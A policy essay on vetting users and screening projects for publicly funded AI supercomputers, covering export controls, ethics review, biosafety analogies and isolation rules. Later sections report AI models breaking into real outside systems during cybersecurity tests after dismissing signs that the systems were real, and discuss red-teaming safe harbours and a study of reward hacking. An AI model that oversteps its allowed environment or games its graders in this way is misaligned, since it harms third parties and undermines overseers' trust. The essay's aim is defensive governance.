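A programme awards computing hours to a project, but the lead researcher decides who else will use them. A large project may add a dozen colleagues and students whom the reviewers have never heard of. User vetting is therefore needed to check who each of them is, where they work and whether they may lawfully have access. These checks cover people and organisations, and reveal little about how a project will use its hours.

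### The checks, in order

Identity comes first, because every later check depends on having the right name.

| Check | Who usually makes it | What it can show | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | The user's university, through its login system | The user controls an account that the university issued | Whether someone else has the password |
| Employer | The programme, with a signature from the employer | The organisation exists and accepts responsibility | How closely it supervises the user |
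| Sanctions and export control | The programme and the employer's compliance office, sometimes a government department | No match on published lists and no known need for a licence | Links under another name, or who will use the results |
| Funding and foreign ties | The applicant declares them and the funder or employer reviews them | Declared grants, second jobs and company owners | Anything the applicant hides |
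| Sub-accounts | The project lead | Someone has vouched for each extra user | Whether the lead really knows them |

Many academic machines use federated login instead of checking users' passports. The machine's login page sends the user to their own university's page to enter their usual password, and the university confirms to the machine that this person holds a current account. The programme therefore relies on the university having checked the person's documents when it hired or enrolled them. When the person leaves and the university closes the account, access to the machine ends too. But the programme also depends on how carefully the university issues accounts.

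To check for sanctions, software compares names with published lists, such as the UK Sanctions List and the US Entity List. Exporters need a licence to send controlled American technology to organisations on the Entity List, which include several Chinese universities. Name matching produces many false alarms. Suppose 2,000 people register in a year and two of them are on a list. If the software flags both, along with 2% of everyone else, staff have to investigate 42 people to find the two.

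Export-control status is harder to determine than a name match, because the law depends on what a person receives as well as who they are. Someone who runs a job on a remote GPU may receive controlled software or technical data, even though they never take possession of the GPU. Under American law, giving controlled technology to a foreign national inside the United States can count as exporting it to that person's country. Research meant for open publication is largely exempt. A compliance officer therefore needs to know the project and the software as well as the user's nationality.

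Checks on funding and foreign ties depend on honest answers. American research agencies require senior researchers to declare their other sources of research support and certify that they do not belong to foreign recruitment schemes that the law classes as malign. An applicant can lie, but a lie gives the agency grounds to cancel the award.

### Isambard-AI relies on the user's institution

The University of Bristol's *Access Terms* create a contract between Bristol and the user's institution. Users see the terms when they first request access, and by accepting them they confirm that they have the authority to bind their institution. Few doctoral students have that authority. A signed agreement with each institution would give Bristol a stronger legal position if something went wrong.

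The institution is fully responsible for complying with British and American export controls and with the National Security and Investment Act 2021, which lets the government review and block deals over sensitive businesses and assets. This responsibility covers the project's results and everyone who gets access. The terms identify logging in from outside the UK as a particular risk. They also state that special regulations control use of the system by "nationals of certain countries", but they don't name the countries, so an applicant from Iran or China cannot tell whether to expect a refusal, a delay or no difficulty.

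Bristol relies on the answers that users give in any due-diligence assessment, a set of questions about the user or the project. Their institution guarantees that the answers are accurate. The project may send and receive data only at locations that it listed in the assessment and that Bristol or UKRI approved. If an answer is false, Bristol can sue for its losses. The institution must also cover third-party claims arising from its use of the machine, while Bristol's own liability is mostly capped at £1,000. These terms give a university good reason to check its staff carefully, but they are much less useful against someone who has no assets and intends to deceive, because a guarantee only helps after the harm is done.

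Under the Bristol Centre for Supercomputing's *Acceptable Use Policy*, each user gets a separate ID for each project and may not share it. Users log in through an approved institution, for example using MyAccessID, a service that connects the login systems of universities and research bodies. The centre can also issue logins at its discretion, and may require a second factor such as a code from a phone.

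Projects can create sub-accounts only for employees of organisations named with them on a UKRI grant, and the institution is liable for what those users do. Read literally, the rule excludes unpaid collaborators and doctoral students who receive a stipend rather than a salary. Bristol may well interpret it more generously, but a rule about who is legally responsible should not depend on that.

### Oak Ridge decides on foreign users itself

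Staff at the Energy Department's Oak Ridge laboratory do more of the vetting themselves. Under the usual steps in the laboratory's user guide, the user's institution signs an agreement with the laboratory, and the project lead approves each account. Users who receive a security token, a device that generates login codes, complete extra paperwork to prove their identity. Foreign nationals then go through the laboratory's own personnel access system, even if they will only log in remotely. The guide has estimated two to five weeks for that step.

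The extra review stems from a departmental order on foreign nationals' access, which sets stricter requirements for some nationalities. Oak Ridge therefore makes a decision about each foreign user, while Bristol mostly relies on the institution's commitments. Oak Ridge has more to protect because it also does nuclear research and other sensitive work. Its approach also requires trained security staff, which university computing centres seldom have. Under either approach, staff cannot know whether an approved user will misuse the machine.

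### The dispute over Soviet-bloc scientists

American universities and security officials fought over these questions in 1985. NSF had just announced $200 million for supercomputer centres at four universities. It knew that several departments were drafting a national policy on foreign users and decided to write its own limits into the contracts. *Limits on NSF supercomputers stir furor on campuses* (Physics Today, September 1985) reports that NSF wanted to bar citizens of Warsaw Pact countries and China.

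Officials feared that visiting scientists would use supercomputers to design weapons or break codes, or would learn enough to copy the machines. Declassified papers in the State Department's *SIG/TT Executive Committee Meeting* (1985) add a diplomatic reason. The United States had persuaded Japan, the only other country that made supercomputers, to require foreign buyers to bar scientists from communist countries from using them. Japan had already refused about three dozen visas on these grounds. American negotiators had promised action at home, where scientists from the same countries had received hundreds of hours of supercomputer time.

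The universities refused to sign. Their administrators argued that the clause violated academic freedom on machines that did no classified work, and that universities should not have to police their visitors. They also pointed out that private companies rented supercomputer time to anyone who could pay. More than half of the engineering doctoral students at American universities were foreign citizens, according to *Curb on Campus Computers*, a 1985 press analysis. In November the governing council of the American Physical Society called the proposed limits "an unprecedented intrusion into institutional academic freedom".

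The Defense Department did not change its position. In July it had said it would try to keep Soviet-bloc students and scholars off virtually every supercomputer in the country (Sanger, 1985, *U.S. to Try to Bar Aliens From Supercomputers*). One of its officials asked why the Soviets should be allowed to use machines in America that the government would not sell them. This was a fair point, but so was the universities' answer about private companies. The State Department counted 65 American-made supercomputers in the country outside the Defense Department. Universities had six, and two private machines were open to any customer.

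NSF gave way, and San Diego and the centre near Princeton accepted a weaker clause that committed them to follow whatever national policy the government eventually adopted. The Princeton group reserved the right to withdraw. Illinois and Cornell rejected even the weaker clause, and NSF dropped it for them.

The interagency group drafting the policy met in August. Every agency except the Energy Department and the White House science office supported a complete ban on visitors using machines that the government owned and ran. The group had three options for university and private machines: a ban enforced through visas, a ban with exceptions, or supervised access, in which each centre's managers would screen what visitors ran. It agreed to treat the NSF centres like private machines and to consult universities, with a ban as its opening position.

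Physics Today's *APS opposes proposed restrictions on NSF supercomputers* describes an alternative that NSF's director, Erich Bloch, offered in September. The centres would keep the machines in locked rooms, give each user a password and send NSF lists of users, which intelligence agencies could also see. Most computing time would go to projects that had passed peer review. Bloch thought outsiders would struggle to break in and wrote that "abuse of authorized access is the more significant concern". A colleague, John Connolly, had the State Department's computers check the names of 700 lead researchers and found two who might be excluded, both Czech. He called it "at most" a 1% problem. His check left out students and junior researchers, so the true number was probably higher.

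By December the dispute over the contracts had ended with no ban in any of them, but the group was still considering visa restrictions. NSF's centres relied instead on passwords, peer review and user lists, and most academic machines still control access in much the same way.

### Security plans for exported supercomputers

The government had far more leverage over machines sold abroad, because the manufacturer needed a licence for each sale. From the mid-1980s the government attached safeguards to these licences. Buyers had to deny access to nationals of countries restricted by COCOM, the committee through which Western governments coordinated export controls against communist states. The rules developed into security plans specific to each machine. Later licence applications had to identify any remote users, their locations and how much computing access they would have. A remote site with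 full access could need its own addition to the plan.

Negotiating a plan could take longer than building the computer. India had already received one Cray supercomputer for weather forecasting when the Indian Institute of Science in Bangalore ordered another, worth $10 million. Cray built it in about 1990. The US and Indian governments then spent two years arguing over how to make sure nobody used it for weapons, and India gave up in December 1992. According to Stuart Auerbach's newspaper report of March 1993, reposted in *Delayed delivery obsoleted sn1205 before delivery* (2021), the machine was on Cray's factory floor in Wisconsin, where staff were using it to test spare parts. By then, India had begun building its own supercomputers.

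Security plans became less common as faster computers spread. In 1995 the Clinton administration expected machines capable of 7,000 million theoretical operations per second to be widely available within two years, so controlling them made little sense, and it loosened the rules that October. Senator Thad Cochran later told the Senate Subcommittee on International Security, Proliferation, and Federal Services that the number of individual licences for supercomputer exports fell by almost 90% after that. Any rule that depends on a fixed level of computing power needs regular revision because faster computers keep becoming widely available.

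### Identity rules for commercial clouds

Cloud companies may ask a customer renting GPUs for little more than an email address and a payment card. In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers to verify the identity of their foreign customers, collecting details such as names, addresses, sources of payment and IP addresses. The providers would also have to make sure that their foreign resellers did the same, and to report foreign customers who trained large AI models that could help with cyberattacks.

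The department had not issued a final rule when President Biden left office a year later. President Trump then revoked the order behind the duty to report AI training. The identity checks rest on an earlier order, from Trump's first term, but they still appear to be only a proposal. That order defines cloud services to include free ones, so it could be read broadly to cover an American university that gives foreign researchers computing time. The main target was commercial providers, and a final rule would need to settle whether such universities are covered.

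Janet Egan and Lennart Heim proposed a narrower scheme in 2023. Cloud companies would apply strict checks only to customers who bought enough compute to train the most advanced models. This would exempt almost all academics, but it would also miss harmful projects that need few GPUs.

A US rule published in the Federal Register in January 2026 makes customer identity checks a condition of export licences for certain advanced chips. Companies that receive the chips in China must have rigorous procedures to identify their customers and keep prohibited parties from using the chips remotely. The rule does not apply to British or American public machines.

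### The November 2026 rule on remote access

For years, American export law largely did not cover remote use. The law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026) explains that the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security concluded in 2009, and again in 2014, that providing cloud computing capacity was not subject to export controls. A Chinese company that could not buy advanced chips could therefore rent them in another country.

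The Bureau of Industry and Security narrowed that exception on 19 November 2026. *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) requires an exporter to get a licence if it knows that advanced chips will go to a data centre that provides significant compute to companies with headquarters in Macau or in any country under an American arms embargo, including China. A company also counts if its ultimate parent has its headquarters there. The rule covers later changes in use, so a data centre that takes on such customers after buying its chips can also need a licence. It exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that suggest products in online shops.

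Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced IC Design* (2026) puts the threshold at 12 million units of total processing performance. This measure multiplies a chip's peak speed, in trillions of operations per second, by the bit length of the numbers it processes. An H100 performs about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, which is 989 × 16 ≈ 15,800 units, so the threshold is about 760 H100s. Linked data centres that share work count as one.

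The rule is in force, though the bureau is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and may revise it. Data centres that already served such customers above the threshold have 90 days, until 17 February, to obtain a licence. According to the bureau's press release, *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026), the rule is meant to stop companies from using data centres in third countries to get round existing controls.

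The basic test does not distinguish between public and private data centres, so it could apply to Isambard-AI, where the threshold equals about 14% of the machine. Companies with Chinese parents would pass the limit only if they held three of the largest six-month Open Access awards, of 320 GPUs each, at the same time, which is unlikely. The rule is aimed less at American public machines, because it controls exports and the use of chips abroad.

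The rule shows why a British programme should ask who owns a company as well as where it is registered. A British subsidiary of a Chinese firm could have a London address and entirely British staff, and still count towards the limit. The rule is about companies with headquarters in China, so it gives no reason to exclude a Chinese student at Bristol. Joint projects with Chinese universities need legal advice, because the bureau's summary refers to "companies" in some places and to an "entity" in others.

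### From an award to permission to use it

Researchers who pass the programme's checks may also need their own employer to approve the work. Lavinda (2026), in *After the Award*, calls the distance between an award and approved use the "authorization gap". She identified 15 schemes that offer AI access to academic or non-profit researchers. Ten met her criteria, of which six came from AI companies, three came from universities or a consortium, and one was NAIRR.

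The schemes' public documents from 19 September 2026 were coded in two separate AI-assisted passes. Where the results differed, Lavinda reported both figures.

| Finding | Schemes out of 10 |
|---|---|
| States who is eligible | 9 |
| Admits only certain types of institution | 5 |
| Does not state how long access lasts | 6 |
| Does not report use or outcomes | 7 |
| Does not state who is liable for use or added users | 5 to 7 |
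| Does not show a clear path from award to use without further action by the institution | 8 to 9 |

Both passes yielded just three hidden requirements that only an institution could meet across all ten schemes. Lavinda had expected many more. The documents were mostly clear about who could apply and much less clear about what happened after an award.

She then followed her own request at an American university to use an AI workspace with 25 places for her research team. The university's policy required staff to contact the IT department before acquiring even free AI tools. Her request covered only public or unrestricted information and asked what approval she needed. The system automatically issued a ticket. After 18 days, nobody had given her a decision, asked for more documents or told her who would decide.

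This is useful evidence that such delays happen, but it cannot show how often. Lavinda was both the researcher and the applicant, and the university may have been working on her request without telling her. The most worrying figure, which concerns the path from award to use, is among the least reliable. The two passes agreed on only five of the ten schemes for that question, and the total includes unclear cases as well as real obstacles. "Not stated" means only that the information was not in the documents she collected. For example, she lists the length of NAIRR awards as unstated, but NAIRR's presentation to applicants gives 12 months.

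Her remedy requires little work. A university should publish where to send such a request, who decides, what evidence the decision-maker needs, how long a decision takes and how to appeal. A compute programme could ask for the decision-maker's name on the application form, before any hours start to expire.

### Delay and exclusion by nationality

Five weeks of vetting would take up more than a third of a three-month Gateway award, and even 18 days would take up a fifth. The simplest solution is to start the award when the lead researcher first logs in. The programme could also begin checks during peer review. Full checks on every applicant would waste effort on unsuccessful ones, so staff could match names against lists at the start and leave questions about funding and ownership for likely winners.

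Excluding researchers by nationality does more harm than delaying their access, because it removes them altogether. Security officials have reasons to consider nationality. China's intelligence law, for example, requires citizens to assist the state's intelligence work, and a government can put pressure on a researcher's family at home. But citizenship is very weak evidence about any one person, and a hostile state can also recruit someone with a British passport.

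A ban would also exclude many more AI researchers than Connolly's two Czechs. The think tank MacroPolo studied authors at the 2022 NeurIPS conference and found that, among the leading researchers at American institutions, 38% had earned their first degree in China and 37% in the United States. Not everyone in the first group is a Chinese citizen, but excluding those who are would badly damage many American AI laboratories.

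The benefit of refusing applicants by nationality depends on what the programme is protecting. Isambard-AI's terms require researchers to make useful results public, so refusing an applicant protects compute time and other users' projects, but not those results. A programme can protect both by checking for specific links, such as a post at a listed military university, an undeclared foreign grant or a parent company in an embargoed country. British programmes also have a legal reason to check links instead of nationality, because the Equality Act 2010 treats discrimination by nationality as race discrimination. Staff who refuse someone because of nationality should be able to name the law that requires it.

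### Safety researchers without a university

Independent researchers do a noticeable share of AI safety work, often on short grants from charities. They may have no employer to confirm their identity, sign an agreement or accept liability. NAIRR requires an eligible American organisation, and half of the schemes in Lavinda's study admitted only certain kinds of institution. An independent researcher could register a company to get round such a rule, but the company would have no compliance office, no track record and no money to pay for any damage.

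A university employer has already checked a researcher's identity and can discipline them for misconduct. For researchers without such an employer, compute programmes can replace the identity check fairly easily by inspecting a passport over video and issuing their own login, as Bristol's policy already allows. The employer's responsibility for the researcher is harder to replace, but a university or established non-profit could act as host, signing the agreement and naming a supervisor in return for a small fee. The programme would then have someone to call if it noticed unusual activity on the researcher's account.

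Larger awards should also require more checking. Suppose an independent researcher wants 2,500 GPU-hours, worth $7,500 at $3 each, to study an open-weight model. Anyone with a payment card could rent the same hours, so refusing the request would do little for security. A passport check, a search of the sanctions lists and two references would be enough, and the researcher would not need a host institution. If the same researcher later requested 100,000 hours, the programme should require a host institution and a full account of who was paying for the work.

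## Screening projects for dangerous uses

A researcher can pass every identity and export check and still propose something dangerous. In 2022 Fabio Urbina and colleagues described an experiment at an American drug-discovery company whose software normally penalised molecules likely to be toxic. The team made it reward toxicity instead, and in under six hours it designed 40,000 molecules, including the nerve agent VX. The researchers, who would all have passed vetting, did this to warn a conference about the risk and made none of the molecules.

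Public funding does not make dangerous work safer. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) expects most academics and non-profits to use subsidised compute well, but recommends oversight because poorly overseen science funding has paid for unjustifiably risky research in other fields. It also calls allocation "a blunt tool", because one user may do useful, harmless and harmful work on the same machine, and because a programme has to know in advance which projects will do harm. Project screening tries to identify those projects before their first job runs.

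The amount of compute a project requests is a poor guide to its danger. *Small models, big threats* (2026) compares the compute needed for harmful campaigns with that used in ordinary research. With the compute for one academic biomedical experiment, someone could generate hundreds of millions of pieces of synthetic content, such as images or words spoken in a cloned voice. A compute limit low enough to prevent this would also block much ordinary research.

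Thresholds written for the largest models can be too high to catch projects that use public compute. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations. An H100 running at 40% of its peak speed performs about 1.4 × 10¹⁸ operations an hour, so reaching the threshold would take about 7 million GPU-hours, five times the largest award in Britain's Open Access call.

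### What British programmes ask now

AIRR mostly relies on an ethics question to screen projects. In its guidance for the Innovator call, UKRI asked whether applicants had identified and assessed the ethical issues in their project and planned how to manage them. The *AI open access call* included a shorter version of this question. UKRI has no ethics criterion for the small Gateway awards. The *Sovereign AI AIRR launch opportunity call for researchers* had none either, although defence and national security was one of its priority areas.

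| Route | Who judges the project | What they consider about risk |
|---|---|---|
| Sovereign AI launch | Independent panel of AI researchers | Not among the three criteria |
| Gateway | One official | Any concerns about the compliance information |
| Innovator | Two peer reviewers | Ethical issues and plans to manage them, one of five criteria |
| Open Access | Other applicants | The same, one of four criteria |

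The Gateway check is light for an award of up to 10,000 GPU-hours, since training one deliberately flawed model can take about one.

The larger calls have a different weakness. Open Access reviewers give each application a single overall star rating, so the average can hide one reviewer's concern about danger. Suppose four reviewers give an application five stars, and the fifth, the only one who knows any virology, gives it one star because it looks dangerous. The mean would be 4.2, which in the earlier example of tiers and draws would put the application in the middle tier, with a chance of an award.

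Officials make the final decision and could still stop the project, but the review form makes it hard to warn them. The *Distributed peer review applicant and reviewer guidance* tells reviewers to leave the notes box hidden from applicants blank, because nobody will use what they write there. Their other comments go to the applicant unedited. The guidance doesn't mention dual use (research that could serve both good and harmful ends) or explain how to refer a dangerous application. A programme should give reviewers a private button for this, and treat serious danger as a reason to stop an application rather than lower its score.

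### Isambard-AI's rules on permitted purposes

The University of Bristol lets a project use Isambard-AI only for the purposes described in its application. The university's terms ban sending malicious software and using the machine for "illegal or immoral purposes", with examples ranging from fraud to terrorism. The Bristol Centre for Supercomputing also bans anything forbidden by the Computer Misuse Act 1990, Britain's main law against hacking. The university can halt any program to protect the system and suspend users who appear to be breaking the terms. For serious breaches, the centre may end a user's access and report crimes to the police.

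These clauses give Bristol strong powers once it discovers misuse. But they don't mention designing pathogens or releasing the weights of a hazardous model, and a team could do either lawfully and within its approved project description. The description therefore matters more than the list of banned purposes, and officials need to check it for dangerous uses before they approve it.

Bristol has a useful procedure for one kind of sensitive research. Scholars who need to store extremist material must first get written permission from a research ethics committee. The university's security team and the centre's director are then told of the approval. A safety researcher who wants to collect harmful model outputs could follow the same procedure.

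The grant terms for Isambard-AI include a broader ethics clause, but it does not cover users' research. University of Bristol's *Schedule 1* requires approval from the relevant body before any ethically sensitive part of the "Project" begins. It defines the Project as buying, running and managing access to the supercomputer, and expressly excludes users' research on it. The same schedule lists AI safety research first among the machine's purposes, and University of Bristol's *Schedule 4* says that the grant supports research on reducing risks from the most advanced AI. A screening process that rejected every test of dangerous capabilities would therefore work against one of the reasons for building the machine.

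### The NAIRR Task Force's plan for ethics review

Before NAIRR existed, *Strengthening and Democratizing the U.S. Artificial Intelligence Innovation Ecosystem* (2023), the final report of the NAIRR Task Force ordered by Congress, proposed a more thorough system. It called for an Ethics Advisory Board of six to eight members, including experts on privacy and civil rights and representatives of users and advocacy groups. The board would help NAIRR's operator write and publish criteria for judging proposals, and would handle complaints. Every user would complete training before getting access and renew it each year. A public register would list each project's questions, methods and data.

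The NAIRR Task Force also recommended the Five Safes, a framework that data archives use to protect confidential records. Reviewers judge separately whether the project, people, setting, data and outputs are safe. Checking the outputs is especially useful for AI, because a harmless-looking project can produce a dangerous model.

The plan was stronger on privacy than on weapons or hacking. Its criteria were to cover privacy, civil rights and civil liberties, so a project to design a virus could have passed if it used no personal data. The board's wider remit included AI risks, but it only had to meet twice a year, which is too seldom to examine individual applications, since the task force wanted panels to review research requests every quarter.

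The NAIRR pilot, which began a year later, took up some of these ideas. It publishes a list of awards and has a separate effort on secure computing for sensitive data, but ethics review was much less prominent in the criteria for its first call. The task force had also tied its standards to the Biden administration's *Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights*, which never had legal force and lost its political backing when the administration changed. NSF could still adopt the task force's board and criteria for the permanent programme.

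### What oversight of dangerous biology offers

Biologists have far more experience of this kind of screening. American research institutions have biosafety committees that examine genetic engineering experiments before they start, under guidelines that the National Institutes of Health (NIH) introduced almost 50 years ago. NIH's *Request for Comment* (2026) proposes to replace those guidelines with a policy that would cover all biohazards, reduce paperwork for low-risk research and strengthen the committees. The consultation closed on 19 October 2026, and the old guidelines apply until NIH completes the new policy.

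The most dangerous experiments face a second set of rules, a 12-page policy on federally funded pathogen research that the White House issued in summer 2026. *美国高风险病原体研究新规为何引发争议* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site Huxiu (虎嗅网), describes the policy. The government will no longer fund seven kinds of research. They include work that could help a pathogen spread or evade the immune system, the revival of extinct pathogens, and "mirror life", meaning microbes built from mirror images of natural molecules. An independent board will replace the funding agencies in reviewing projects that might fall into these categories. Anyone who breaks the rules can lose their federal funding and be barred from new life-science grants for up to five years. According to CIDRAP's *Feds shut down ‘dangerous’ gain-of-function research, tighten oversight of foreign collaboration*, the government is also tightening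 oversight of work with foreign partners.

Many scientists dislike the policy's wording. Marc Lipsitch, a Stanford epidemiologist who has long wanted stricter controls, told reporters that it could turn out too loose or too strict. Gigi Gronvall, a biosecurity specialist at Johns Hopkins, thinks it will discourage all research on infectious disease. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter rules fear more confusion about what the government will fund. Agencies have 120 days to publish detailed guidance.

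Excessive caution has already delayed research. Forty projects that the government paused in 2025 remain on hold, about half of them on tuberculosis. Critics point out that tuberculosis spreads slowly and is treatable.

There is little evidence on whether such oversight reduces accidents or misuse, because serious accidents are rare and nobody can count the experiments that researchers decided not to propose. There is better evidence on how the process can fail. In 2023 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes, criticised the previous rules because they did not define the main test for sending a project to federal review. Agencies could interpret the test differently, and they had referred only a handful of projects in about five years.

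The rules also apply mainly to publicly funded experiments. The White House would need Congress to pass a law to control privately funded ones. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* describes the same gap in the screening of orders for synthetic DNA. A compute programme's rules likewise do not apply to commercial clouds.

Three features of the biology system are worth copying: a short list of named hazards, reviewers independent of the people awarding the money, and lighter review for low-risk work. The list should include examples from the first day so that applicants don't have to guess what it covers.

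### A hazard questionnaire and triage

An applicant could answer five yes-or-no questions, with a paragraph of explanation for each yes.

| Question | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Could the project design or improve a pathogen, toxin or chemical weapon, or train a model to do so? | The American list of banned experiments, with chemical weapons added |
| 2. Will it look for ways to break into software or networks? | The Computer Misuse Act, which makes unauthorised access a crime |
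| 3. Will it release model weights, and could they help someone with either of those things? | No settled rule |
| 4. Will an AI agent run code or commands? | The 2026 incidents described below |
| 5. Will it deliberately make a model more dangerous or less controllable? | The needs of safety research |

Question 3 has the weakest legal basis. In January 2025 the US Commerce Department introduced export controls on the weights of the most powerful closed models, but in May it announced that it would withdraw them. The controls never applied to published weights. Release still deserves its own question because nobody can recall weights once others have downloaded them.

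Applications would then go through these steps.

1. **Triage.** Two trained officials read the answers and the project description within five working days. They clear the project if every answer is no and the description agrees. They can also clear a yes that the applicant has fully explained.
2. **Expert review.** Two specialists in the relevant hazard examine each flagged project within 15 working days. They must not be competing for the same hours. They consider what a hostile person could do with the results that they cannot already do with public tools, and whether a safer design would answer the same research question.
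3. **Decision.** A named official clears the project, sets conditions or refuses it, and gives written reasons.
4. **Appeal.** Someone who took no part in the decision reviews it within 20 working days. The applicant may submit new evidence.

Triage and expert review would take four weeks at most. Open Access reviewers have three to four weeks, so a programme could screen projects during their review with little extra delay. Screening has to finish before any draw, or a project that officials later refuse could take compute hours from a safe one.

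The screening workload is manageable. AIRR's portal handled around 900 projects in about eight months. If triage took ten minutes per project, it would take officials 150 hours. If they flagged 10% of projects and two experts each spent three hours on every flagged project, expert review would take another 540 hours. The total of 690 hours is well under one full-time post over the same period. However, officials who fear blame will tend to flag too many projects, so the programme should publish how many it flags, restricts and refuses each year, and how many decisions it reverses on appeal.

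A questionnaire works best on honest applicants who haven't thought about misuse, since a dishonest applicant can deny that their project has dangerous uses. A false answer would give the programme a clear reason to end the award, but usage monitoring has to detect it first.

### Why safety research can look like misuse

Safety researchers often have to produce the behavior they want to prevent. They ask a model to plan an attack to find out whether it could help an attacker, and they try to break safeguards to test them. A reviewer who sees only the prompts may be unable to distinguish the first version of these experiments from misuse.

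*The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) describes tests for dangerous capabilities as necessary, including tests of a model's knowledge of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It also calls for better ways to reveal abilities that a model rarely shows. But it distinguishes testing a model from drawing more dangerous capabilities out of it, and warns that methods for the latter may be too sensitive to share.

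Expert reviewers can use the same distinction. A project that measures what a published model can do adds little danger, because anyone can download the model. A project that trains the model to do more creates a new hazard, even if the team has good reasons. The earlier example of a project that pretrains models with and without text about dangerous biology falls between the two. The unfiltered models might contain no more dangerous knowledge than public models, in which case restricting them would achieve little. If the team added specialist texts to make the contrast clearer, keeping those weights private would make sense.

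The publication rules at Isambard-AI and NAIRR also need an exception for hazardous findings. Each programme could agree in writing that the team will publish its method and overall scores but withhold the most dangerous details. Without such an agreement, a careful researcher might break the terms of the award by keeping an attack method private.

### A safe harbour for good-faith testing

Researchers who test commercial models also risk losing access to them. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming*, Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues (2024) report that companies' terms of service banned many standard safety tests, such as attempts to bypass a model's safeguards. OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts during public-interest research. The team found evidence of an appeals process at only three of the seven companies it examined. Its account of how this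 affected researchers comes from its members' own experience and informal discussions, so it does not show how common suspensions were.

They asked companies to make two commitments. Under a legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue researchers who tested its models in good faith and followed its rules for reporting flaws. The company could not be the sole judge of good faith. Under a technical safe harbour, it would try not to suspend such researchers' accounts and, after an open appeal, would reinstate anyone it had penalised by mistake.

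In return, researchers would test only the systems covered by the agreement, avoid harming users or reading private data, and report flaws promptly. They would usually keep the details confidential for 90 days to give the company time to fix the flaws. Longpre and colleagues argue that the agreement would not protect criminals, because protection depends on what a researcher did and can be denied afterwards. The protection would cover civil lawsuits but not prosecution, since a company cannot promise immunity from criminal law.

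Companies may worry about opening their models to strangers, so under the proposal a university or NAIRR would approve researchers and give them access through its own API keys, the codes that identify a customer to the service. The company could trace any misuse to the organisation that approved the user. Meta has worked with the University of Michigan in a similar way to give researchers access to social media data. OpenAI extended its protections to some safety research after reading an early draft of the proposal, though the scope of those protections remained partly unclear.

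Public compute partly solves this problem by letting researchers run open-weight models without a company account, but the machine's operator can still suspend their access. Isambard-AI's terms ban "offensive" and "abusive" use, and a team that generates thousands of abusive messages to test a filter could appear to break them. A programme should therefore have its own safe harbour. The approval letter would list the risky activities in the team's plan as permitted uses. Staff could immediately pause a job that alarmed them, but they would contact the team before suspending its accounts. The protection would end if the team went beyond the plan or hid an accident.

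### Isolation and incident reports after the 2026 breaches

A well-meaning test can harm people outside it. Between July and September 2026, Anthropic disclosed four cases in which its Claude models broke into real outside systems during cybersecurity tests. According to the company's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), testers had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a configuration error had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository. The models discounted signs that the systems were real, though Anthropic found no attempt to conceal their actions.

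Other companies had similar problems. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during testing, and *The Indian Express* reported in September that Google's Gemini had entered three companies' systems. If well-funded companies with large security teams can make this mistake, a university group using a shared supercomputer can too.

Separating users from each other is not enough to prevent it. Waseem, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *AI Sandbox*, describe a Finnish prototype that keeps organisations, projects and services apart and logs what administrators do. Those controls protect one tenant's data from another, but an agent could stay inside its own project and still attack a company on the internet. Projects that answer yes to both question 2 and question 4 should therefore meet further requirements:

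- The operator blocks all outside connections from the test by default. Agents get software and data from copies stored on the machine.
- Immediately before each run, a program tries to contact a harmless outside address. The run starts only if the attempt fails, and the check repeats while the agent is working.
- The test environment contains no real passwords or access keys.
- The safety plan does not depend on the model's restraint. A model that believes it is in a simulation may treat a real company as part of the exercise.
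- A named person can stop the run at any hour.

The second requirement is the most important, because the Anthropic incidents resulted from a connection the testers had not intended. A written policy against internet access would not have revealed it.

Bristol's rules require users to tell the university if they learn that Isambard's security has been compromised, but only "strongly" encourage them to report other breaches of the centre's security policies. Neither rule clearly requires a report if an agent attacks an outside company and leaves Isambard undamaged. A programme could require teams to stop the run at once, preserve the logs and tell the operator within 24 hours. The operator would warn the owner of the affected system, and the team would explain the cause in writing within two weeks. Teams that report promptly should keep their safe-harbour protection, since the threat of losing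 an award would give them a reason not to report.

### Three projects go through screening

A university group's request for 9,000 GPU-hours to study how models learn to cheat passes screening. The group will train several hundred small models on coding exercises and record when they start exploiting mistakes in the marking program. It answers yes to question 4, because the models' code has to run somewhere, and to question 5, because it will deliberately produce models that cheat. It explains that the code consists of short exercises and runs in a closed container without a network connection.

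The officials check the container settings and clear the project in three days. They don't send it to experts because that would only delay it. A model that cheats at homework doesn't help an attacker, and these models are weaker than ones anybody can download.

A request from a non-profit and a university for 60,000 GPU-hours is approved with conditions. They want to test how well AI agents can break into computer networks, using copies of typical office networks that they have built. They will first test published models, then train one of them on records of past attacks to see how much it improves. They plan to release everything, including the trained model.

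The experts have few concerns about the first part, as long as the agents cannot leave the test network. The second part would leave the team with a better hacking tool than it started with. The official approves the project on four conditions.

1. The team meets all the isolation requirements. It receives 5,000 hours for the published models, and the rest only after the operator has watched a full test.
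2. The trained model's weights stay encrypted on the machine. The team deletes them at the end of the project unless the programme agrees otherwise.
3. The team publishes its scores and advice for defenders. If it finds new software flaws, it tells the people who maintain the software and waits 90 days before releasing details.
4. The approval letter lists the planned attacks as permitted use, so nobody suspends the team for running them.

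The team objects that other scientists cannot check its results without the weights. The objection is reasonable, so the official changes the second condition to let two named laboratories run their own tests on the same machine.

Reviewers refuse a request from an experienced group of virologists for 20,000 GPU-hours to train a model that redesigns the surface protein of an influenza virus. The model would propose changes that let the virus escape existing antibodies, so that vaccine makers could prepare for them. The group would publish the weights and the best designs. All its members have passed vetting.

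The experts take the vaccine benefit seriously, but the official refuses the application because the project's main output would be instructions for evading human immunity, one of the categories on the American list. Keeping the weights private would not help much, because the designs themselves are dangerous and the group considers publishing them essential.

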